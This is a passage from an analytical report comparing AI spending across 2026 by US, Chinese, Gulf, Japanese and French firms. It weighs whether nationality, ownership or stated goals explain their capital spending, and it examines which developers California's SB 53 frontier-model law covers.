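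The stakes in AI companies are the most certain part of this investment, because the investors have already paid for them. In July 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in a message that Wired published that Gulf investment would probably enrich dictators, but that staying at the frontier without it was becoming much harder. MGX joined Anthropic's funding round in February 2026.

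When the two states announced their plans, they had much less computing capacity than the plans called for. At the end of 2025 G42 was still building the first 200 megawatts for OpenAI, 4% of the planned campus, and Humain was working on its first sites in Riyadh and Dammam. Microsoft already had chips equivalent to about 21,500 Nvidia A100s running in the UAE, but they served the American company's cloud business and added little to the UAE's own research.

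Gulf investors also fund data centres in the United States. MGX backs Stargate, and in October 2025 it joined BlackRock, Microsoft and Nvidia in agreeing to buy Aligned Data Centers, an American operator, for $40 billion.

### Why an oil state can accept other terms

A listed company whose shareholders expect a return of 10% a year should turn down a data centre that is likely to earn 6%. A state that depends on oil revenue might accept it, because the data centre would still earn money if the oil price collapsed. For that reason, the same data centre is worth more to Saudi Arabia than to Microsoft. The state may also want things that shareholders wouldn't pay for, such as skilled jobs, influence in Washington or a secure supply of chips.

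A state fund like MGX can also wait longer, because it has no public shareholders who can sell in a panic and its backers can add oil money when lenders would refuse. In November 2026, SoftBank had public shareholders and no such backers.

But the UAE can wait longer than Saudi Arabia for its investments to pay off. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2025 that Saudi Arabia needed an oil price of more than $90 a barrel to balance its budget, while the UAE needed about $50. Oil cost less than $70 for much of that year. Humain therefore has to compete for money with new cities, stadiums and ordinary government spending, so its targets for 2034 deserve more doubt than Abu Dhabi's. Chips are also a poor substitute for an oil field, because they need replacing after about five years.

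### How US licences limit the Gulf

Since 2023 the United States has required licences to export its most advanced AI chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia, so the two countries can't buy as many as they can afford. In November 2025 it allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, with conditions on security and reporting. Each chip needs about two kilowatts, including the equipment around it, so 35,000 need about 70 megawatts. That is little more than 1% of either the Abu Dhabi campus's capacity or Humain's 2034 target.

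American companies can obtain chip licences for their own data centres in the Gulf, as Microsoft has done. The Gulf states will get many of the chips only if an American company operates them, so they have a strong reason to host American customers. Chinese customers are a poor alternative, particularly under the November 2026 rule on data centres that serve them.

G42 removed equipment made by China's Huawei to keep its access to American technology. The US government later also linked early chip licences to matching Emirati investment, and the UAE has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Some of the Gulf's investment in American AI is therefore partly a way to get chips, so the total is an unreliable measure of how much the investors believe in AGI.

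### Japanese and Gulf models

Japan is a US ally and can buy Nvidia's chips freely, so export controls don't explain its lack of a frontier developer. SB Intuitions, which belongs to SoftBank's Japanese phone company, aims to build a home-grown model that handles Japanese well, and by 2025 it had built one with about 460 billion parameters, called Sarashina. Nikkei reported in 2024 that the phone company would spend 150 billion yen on computing equipment for generative AI over two years, after 20 billion yen in 2023. The two sums total about $1.1 billion, and SoftBank has put nearly 60 times as much into OpenAI.

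Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre, wanted to make the UAE a leading source of open-weight models. In 2024 its parent body promised $300 million to support its Falcon models. The largest, Falcon 180B, was one of the best open-weight models when it appeared in September 2023. The institute trained the 180-billion-parameter model on 3.5 trillion tokens, using about 3.8 × 10²⁴ calculations. Fifteen months later, DeepSeek used slightly fewer calculations to train V3, a far better model.

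Abu Dhabi had enough computing power in 2023 to train a model on the scale of DeepSeek's V3, so money and chips alone don't explain why it fell behind. DeepSeek also had better methods and a team that kept improving them. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute later concentrated on smaller models, and the largest in its 2025 Falcon-H1 family has 34 billion parameters. A rich investor can avoid having to build a research team by buying part of a company that already has one, as Son and MGX have done.

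### One project in four countries

Son's plan for superintelligence starts in Japan, but some of OpenAI's money has come from the UAE, the planned French site would provide computing power, and most of OpenAI's research takes place in the United States. A ranking by nationality therefore depends on what is counted. Japan hardly appears in a ranking by models, but in a ranking by investment, SoftBank alone puts Japan ahead of every country in Europe. A ranking by data centres credits France and the UAE with machines that may run another country's models. None of these rankings measures control. A 13% stake doesn't let Son direct OpenAI's research, and G42 still needs the US government's permission to buy its chips.

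## Does country or company type explain the differences?

If nationality determined how a company approached AI, American developers would resemble one another more than they resembled Chinese or European ones. The table compares the main cases, with spending given as capex in the third quarter of 2026 unless noted otherwise.

| Company | Stated goal | Latest spending | Capital intensity | Main source of money | Who controls it | Main limit |
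|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (US) | AGI | $20.9 billion of operating costs | Rents most capacity | Investors and customers | Nonprofit that appoints the board | Money |
| Anthropic (US) | "Powerful AI" that benefits humanity | $17.6 billion of operating costs | 3% (first half of 2026) | Customers and investors | Board, with a trust that picks some directors | Computing power |
| Meta (US) | "Personal superintelligence" | $34.9 billion | 54% | Advertising | Mark Zuckerberg | Cash flow |
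| Alphabet (US) | Better products, and AGI at Google DeepMind | $51.4 billion | 40% | Advertising, cloud and share sales | Founders with about half the votes | Cash flow |
| Microsoft (US) | "Humanist superintelligence" and business software | $45.2 billion | 49% | Software and cloud | No controlling shareholder | Late data centres |
| Amazon (US) | Meeting cloud demand | $78.7 billion | 39% | Cloud, shops and advertising | No controlling shareholder | Cash flow |
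| Apple (US) | Better devices | $9.0 billion in fiscal 2026 | 1.9% | Device sales | No controlling shareholder | No frontier model of its own |
| Alibaba (China) | Superintelligence | $7.5 billion | 19% | Shopping and cloud | Partners who nominate most directors | Chips |
| Tencent (China) | Better apps | $12.2 billion | 39% | Games, advertising and payments | No controlling shareholder | Chips |
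| DeepSeek (China) | AGI | $1.6 billion on infrastructure, January to July 2026 | About 2,300% | Investors, and earlier a hedge fund | Liang Wenfeng | Chips |
| Mistral (France) | AI that businesses can control | $1.2 billion planned for 2026 | About 100% | Investors, banks and customers | Founders and investors | Revenue |
| SoftBank (Japan) | Superintelligence | $30 billion put into OpenAI in 2026 | Not comparable | Borrowing and share sales | Masayoshi Son | Debt |

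Apple and Meta are at opposite ends of the range for large profitable companies, although their headquarters are within 20 miles of each other in California. Tencent's capital intensity is the same as Amazon's.

### How much each country spends

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capex in 2026, according to Fitzgerald. That is about 2.3% of annual US output, which is roughly $32 trillion. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds up to $88 billion from SpaceX, which owns xAI, for a maximum of $828 billion. By comparison, the US government spends about $1 trillion a year on defence. The capex totals include Amazon's warehouses, data centres abroad and many imported chips, so they measure the companies' budgets rather than what AI adds to the American economy.

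In 2025 investors put $285.9 billion into private AI companies in the United States, about 23 times the $12.4 billion they put into those in China, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. California alone received $218 billion (The Next Web, 2026). By comparison, the US government awarded about $20.4 billion in AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024.

The 23-to-one ratio exaggerates the difference between the two countries, partly because it leaves out government money. Oninvest's *Who will be out of work* reports the survey's estimate that Chinese state funds have put about $184 billion into AI companies since 2000. That averages a little over $7 billion a year, and including it would reduce the ratio to about 14 to one.

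Private investment figures also leave out what large companies spend from their own cash. Alibaba and Tencent together spent $19.7 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, more than all the private AI investment China received in 2025. The four American companies spent $210 billion in the same quarter, nearly 11 times as much.

Figures for computing power are less reliable. Oninvest reports that the United States has more than 5,000 data centres and China 449, but this count includes small server halls and one-gigawatt campuses alike. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) measured computing performance instead and found about 75% of it in the United States and 15% in China. However, it identified only a minority of the world's large AI clusters, and Chinese companies have reasons to keep theirs secret.

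### What an all-out AGI project was supposed to cost

Spending on this scale would have surprised people who studied AGI a few years ago. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) asked what a government might spend if it thought a massive engineering effort could produce AGI within a few years. They used the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme as models. At its peak, each cost about 0.4% of US GDP, equivalent to roughly $80 billion a year in 2020. They thought a project of this size would be "effectively beyond the means of the private sector".

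Amazon spent almost that much in the third quarter of 2026. At today's output, 0.4% is about $128 billion, and Meta expects to spend more than that in 2026. The comparison somewhat overstates the companies' effort, because they divide their budgets among many products and customers, while the Manhattan Project had one goal. But OpenAI alone expects to spend an average of $171 billion a year on computing power and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030.

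No AI laboratory had multibillion-dollar annual funding in 2020, although five technology companies had research budgets above $10 billion. Levin and Maas also took this restraint as a sign that no laboratory could make a convincing case that AGI was close, since somebody in Silicon Valley would otherwise have paid for it.

By that reasoning, the 2026 budgets suggest that many rich people now think AGI is close. Low spending was hard to reconcile with a widespread belief in imminent AGI, but high spending is weaker evidence for that belief because it has other explanations, such as customers who want to rent chips.

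### The case for a national explanation

Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* makes the best-known version of the argument that country matters most. American companies are pouring money into data centres to reach AGI, it argues, while Chinese ones compete on three other things:

- **Efficiency.** Chinese developers get more performance from fewer chips, with methods such as mixture-of-experts models and less precise arithmetic.
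- **Adoption.** They give models away so that people all over the world build on them, then sell services around them. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.
- **Physical integration.** They put AI into cars, phones and robots. ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE, for example, launched a phone with an assistant that can operate other apps.

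Brookings attributes the differences between Chinese and American companies to necessity and government policy. Export controls and smaller budgets keep Chinese companies from matching American computing power. Beijing's AI Plus programme supports the use of AI in manufacturing, science, education and health care, and the latest five-year plan makes robots and other physical AI a target industry. The 2025 plan for AI Plus aims for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027, but it has no comparable target for building AGI.

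Companies in China also have a commercial reason to favour robots. Weiru Chen, a business professor quoted in INSEAD Knowledge's *China's AI Involution*, says that moving parts make up 55% of the cost of a humanoid robot, and that Asian manufacturers have an advantage in making those parts. Competition among language models in China is so fierce that a developer may struggle to profit from one. Robots are harder to copy, so companies might well prefer to invest in them even if the government had no preference.

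This is a fair description of Chinese government policy. Beijing has said far more about using AI than about building AI that surpasses people. In September 2025, The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* made a similar point about the government's priorities.

### Where the national explanation fails

The argument is much weaker as a description of Chinese companies. Brookings itself names two important exceptions. Liang Wenfeng runs DeepSeek, China's most famous AI start-up, and Eddie Wu runs Alibaba's cloud business, the largest in the country. Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax also say they are working towards AGI, and ByteDance has a long-term research programme for it. Among the large Chinese developers, Tencent fits the description best.

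In early 2025, Tao, Han and colleagues similarly found in *Chasing Artificial General Intelligence* that several leading Chinese companies had openly declared AGI their goal, although the central government had not formally adopted it. The government's position was also less settled than the national explanation suggests. The Politburo stressed the importance of AGI in April 2023, and provinces including Guangdong and Anhui then published guidelines for developing it.

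Efficiency is also weak evidence that a developer has modest goals. Liang uses fewer calculations per token because he has fewer chips, and he puts the savings into research towards AGI. American developers have adopted many of the same methods, and no one takes this as a sign that they have lost interest in superintelligence.

Chinese developers also differ in whether they sell their models as cheap substitutes. DeepSeek's R1 cost about $2.19 per million output tokens in early 2025, less than a twentieth of the price of OpenAI's comparable model. But *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) finds that Moonshot did not price its Kimi K3 as a discount product. K3 came close to the frontier on popular tests and cost $15 per million output tokens, roughly seven times R1's price but well below the $50 charged for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Moonshot either thought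 customers would pay for quality or had too few chips to serve everyone at a lower price.

The gap in capex between Chinese and American tech giants has become fairly small relative to revenue. Alibaba and Tencent together spent 28% of their revenue on capex in the third quarter of 2026, while the four big American spenders spent 43%. Including Apple at its average quarterly rate lowers the American figure to about 35%, leaving a gap of seven percentage points. The gap between Meta and Apple is more than seven times as large. But the two Chinese companies were spending only about 10% of their revenue a year earlier, and much of the increase came from one exceptional quarter at Tencent.

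Country has a stronger effect on what companies can buy. DeepSeek pays more than five times the usual price for a server with Nvidia's best chips, and Beijing has worsened the chip shortage by limiting imports of Nvidia's H200 to help Chinese chip makers. Alibaba may have to lower its data centre target because of an American rule. An American company with the same goals and revenue would face none of these problems.

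The shortage has affected the quality of Chinese models less than their developers' budgets. Epoch AI finds that every frontier model since 2023 has been American, but The Next Web, citing the Stanford survey, reports that American and Chinese models have swapped the lead several times and that the latest gap is under three percentage points. The reports use different measures of ability, but on both, China is much closer to the United States in model quality than in funding.

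### Meta and Apple

Comparing two companies in the same country removes most of these complications. Meta and Apple can both buy Nvidia's chips, borrow cheaply and hire from the same pool of engineers. Both make consumer products, and neither has a large cloud business. Yet Meta's capital intensity is 54%, while Apple's is 1.9%.

The companies' products explain some of the difference between Meta and Apple. Meta's apps run on Meta's servers, while much of Apple's computing runs on chips that iPhone owners have already bought. Spare cash cannot explain the difference, because Apple has more of it. Apple had $136 billion left after paying for everything it built in fiscal 2026, while Meta's free cash flow was negative in the latest quarter. Chips cannot explain the difference either.

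Meta's and Apple's spending in 2024 gives a rough idea of how much this matters. That year, Meta had not yet reorganised its AI work around superintelligence. It spent 24% of its revenue on capex, while Apple spent about 2%. The gap has since grown by about 30 percentage points, from 22 to 52. Better advertising systems, more expensive memory and the Muse agent explain part of the increase. The rest is consistent with Zuckerberg's belief that reaching superintelligence late would be disastrous, which Apple's executives do not appear to share.

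The effect of founder control is harder to separate from the effect of belief, because Zuckerberg has both. His votes let him act on his opinion, but they would also have let him pay out the cash. A chief executive at Apple who shared his opinion would have had to persuade the board, as well as shareholders used to receiving about $100 billion a year.

### Amazon and Meta

Amazon also spends heavily and had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, but it has no controlling founder, and Andy Jassy doesn't justify its budget with superintelligence. Microsoft spends 49% of its revenue on capex and has no controlling shareholder either. So a company can spend this heavily without a founder who holds most of the votes or an executive who justifies the budget with superintelligence.

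Amazon can point to a backlog of contracted cloud orders. Meta has only begun to build a cloud business, so it has to rely on its expectations for future products.

Those contracts depend partly on other companies' belief in AGI. OpenAI and Anthropic account for as much as 40% of the AWS backlog. Without their orders, the backlog would still be about $350 billion, above the $200 billion total a year earlier. Other customers alone could therefore justify a large increase in Amazon's spending, though probably not the full increase.

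Amazon and Meta would probably react differently to bad news. If AI research stalled but businesses kept renting chips, Amazon would have little reason to stop building, whereas Zuckerberg would lose his main argument for building early. If research went well but customers disappeared, Amazon would have to cut back and Meta might not.

### Alibaba and Tencent

Alibaba and Tencent have the same government and home market and face the same American export controls, but their goals differ. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, calls superintelligence the company's ultimate aim, while Tencent mainly wants to improve and defend its apps. Alibaba, which has the larger goal, also spent about two and a half times as much as Tencent in the third quarter of 2025.

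A year later, Tencent's quarterly spending was 60% higher than Alibaba's, though neither company had adopted the other's goal. Single quarters can mislead because chips arrive in large batches. Over the 12 months to September 2026, the two were almost level, with capex of about $28 billion at Tencent and $26 billion at Alibaba.

Ambition therefore cannot explain why the order changed. The supply of chips explains some of the change, because Chinese chips improved and Tencent found more capacity to rent. But Alibaba had access to the same chips and also designs its own. The best remaining explanation is that Tencent rethought its business after it made a valuable model and began to fear for WeChat.

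Tencent's managers also had to believe something about AI, but only that a competitor's assistant might take over the tasks people do in WeChat, which is a much more ordinary belief than Zuckerberg's. Google has a similar fear about Search, and it too spends about 40% of its revenue on capex. A company with plenty of cash and a threatened business can therefore spend as much as one racing to build AGI.

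### OpenAI and DeepSeek

OpenAI and DeepSeek both want to build AGI, and neither has an older business to protect. In 2025 OpenAI spent $34 billion, roughly 240 times DeepSeek's spending of about $140 million. Stated goals are evidently a very poor guide to budgets when two companies have such different access to money.

The companies in this comparison differ in both country and capital, so it cannot show which matters more. Safe Superintelligence is an American company that can buy chips freely, and its goal is at least as ambitious as OpenAI's, but it had raised only about $3 billion by late 2025. Mistral can also buy Nvidia's chips, and its budget is small too. Besides access to chips, a company needs a reason for investors or customers to give it tens of billions of dollars, and ChatGPT gave OpenAI a very good one.

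DeepSeek's small budget was also partly Liang's choice. When he did look for investors in 2026, he quickly found more than $23 billion, and DeepSeek began spending about $230 million a month on infrastructure. OpenAI's operating costs averaged about $5.6 billion a month over the first three quarters, about 25 times as much. These are different kinds of spending, but the comparison suggests that the gap has shrunk a great deal.

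Liang had much more money to spend in that time, though his goal did not grow tenfold. The effects of country and capital are also hard to separate for DeepSeek, since a company that pays five times as much for a server needs five times as much money for the same computing power.

### Whether investors can stop the spending

The large American companies could once ignore investors because they paid for data centres from their own profits, but that is changing. Fitzgerald calculates that the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta fell to $62.4 billion in the 12 months to September 2026, from $209.1 billion a year earlier. Most of the fall came in a single quarter. Of the four, only Microsoft had positive free cash flow in the third quarter.

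Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13% the day after it reported its results, erasing about $500 billion of its value, and Amazon's fell by roughly 7%, according to Chittum. On 30 October the companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in value, though a poor forecast from the chip maker Intel contributed. The Nasdaq Composite fell by another 5.5% on 5 November, which Reuters called the darkest day for tech stocks in a year. Investors worried about how companies would finance their data centres, what they would earn from them and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow construction.

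But investors did not sell shares simply because a company spent heavily. Microsoft's shares rose by about 4% after it reported a higher capital intensity than Alphabet or Amazon, because its revenue and profit had beaten forecasts. Google's cloud revenue had doubled, but Search had disappointed. Luke Lango, an analyst quoted by Gerut, described Alphabet's difficulty as "a 'how do we pay for it' problem" and thought there was no lack of demand.

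So far, none of the four companies has cut its 2026 spending forecast in response to falling share prices. Microsoft's $5 billion reduction was due to late deliveries, and Meta raised the bottom of its range. All the early guidance for 2027 is for higher spending, and Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a combined $1 trillion that year.

A $1 trillion budget would give investors more influence. If the four spend $730 billion in 2026 and their operations produce about that much cash, they break even. If that cash then grows 20%, to $876 billion, the $1 trillion budget would leave them $124 billion short. They could raise that much, since Alphabet alone announced an $84.8 billion share sale in June. But they would have to raise it again the next year, perhaps at a worse price.

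Shareholders have few other ways to intervene. Zuckerberg can outvote all other shareholders at Meta, and Alphabet's founders have nearly that much power. Shareholders could more easily replace the managers of Amazon or Microsoft, but many contracts are already signed. Alphabet's commitments total $1.08 trillion and run past 2031, according to Rijo, so even new managers could not cancel all of its spending at once.

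Companies without large profits are more exposed to market downturns. SoftBank stopped investing aggressively within weeks of the sell-off, and OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027. Anthropic, however, raised $81.3 billion the month the Nasdaq plunged. Investors were still willing to fund AI companies but had become more selective, so they are more likely to change which companies can afford to pursue AGI than to stop the pursuit altogether.

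### Which developers California's law reaches

Governments that want to supervise the most ambitious developers cannot easily write a law about ambition, so they identify those companies by things they can measure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, uses computing power and revenue.

Under definitions published by the California Department of Technology, a frontier model is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Every frontier developer must publish some information about its models and report serious incidents, but only large ones must publish a plan for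 managing catastrophic risks.

Before passing the law, legislators narrowed it by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million and excluding models below the computing threshold, according to an analysis by the California Assembly.

The law's obvious targets are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Each has far more than $500 million in revenue, including its affiliates, though these companies rarely publish how much computing power they use. Brookings estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies.

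Chinese developers publish enough detail to estimate their training compute. The table does this with figures from *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), assuming the usual six operations per active parameter per token, as *UberWeb* (2026) also does. It includes Meta's older Llama 3.1 for comparison.

| Model | Developer | Training operations | Share of California's threshold | Developer's revenue in 2025 |
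|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 3% | Not published |
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3% | $7 million |
| GLM-4.5 | Zhipu | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 4% | $105 million |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 5% | Over $100 billion |
| Llama 3.1 | Meta | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 38% | About $200 billion |

Two other estimates for DeepSeek V3 are close to this one. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) calculates 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations, and *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) uses 3.0 × 10²⁴. All four Chinese models in the table would also fall below the European Union's threshold for models with "systemic risks", which is a tenth of California's.

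These models are from 2024 and 2025, and their successors are probably much closer to the threshold. At V3's efficiency, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 85 million chip-hours. Liang said DeepSeek had the equivalent of 20,000 H-series chips in May 2026, so the run would take about six months using all of them. DeepSeek probably wouldn't devote all its chips to one model for that long, but it could use its new money to buy chips that are several times faster.

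If DeepSeek did cross the computing threshold, its revenue might not keep it out of the stricter category. The law counts any company "under common control" as an affiliate, according to the text published by CounselStack. Liang also controls the hedge fund High-Flyer, which may have earned more than $700 million in 2025. DeepSeek could therefore count as a large frontier developer because of High-Flyer's earnings from trading shares. California would still struggle to enforce the law against a company in Hangzhou.

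Mistral's Large 4 almost certainly falls below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Mistral used about 5.8 million chip-hours to train it, so each chip would have had to average nearly five quadrillion operations a second to reach the threshold. That is about the maximum speed of Nvidia's best chips at 8-bit precision, and chips usually run at less than half their maximum speed during training.

Apple has more than enough revenue, but the law may not cover it because it adapts Google's Gemini models. The law applies to a developer that has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. Google's training run would make Google a frontier developer, but Apple would become one only if its own additional training were enormous. This is sensible for a business-first company, but it also means that a start-up with a much larger goal could build on another developer's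 open-weight model and stay outside the law.

The most serious gap is that the revenue threshold, which spares small companies from paperwork, would also exempt Safe Superintelligence, a company that exists solely to build superintelligence. It has no product, so it would have no revenue and would not need to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Yet it could afford to train a frontier model at any time. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed for V3, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $170 million, or 6% of what Safe Superintelligence had raised by late 2025.

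It also leaves out investors. SoftBank's 13% stake in OpenAI is too small to make the two companies affiliates, and SoftBank doesn't train frontier models itself. Amazon builds data centres for Anthropic, but the duties fall on Anthropic because it trains the models there.

The computing threshold will probably cover many more companies as chips improve. JD Supra cites a projection of about 30 models above 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to supervise a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. Raising it would spare followers such as Mistral, but it would also make it easier for an efficient developer to develop dangerous abilities without crossing it.

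California can still change its definitions. The Department of Technology must recommend updates to the legislature by 1 January 2027 and every year after. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, says one of the remaining choices is which companies the law should cover. It also notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

One option is to replace the revenue test with a test of yearly spending on AI research and computing power. A threshold of $500 million would have excluded DeepSeek in 2025 and covered it in 2026, when it began to spend heavily. It could also cover Safe Superintelligence before the company had sold anything. But the Department has to prefer definitions that outsiders can verify, and companies rarely separate AI research from the rest of their spending. Developers would have to report those figures, including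 spending on rented computing power, before regulators could use them to decide whom the law covers.
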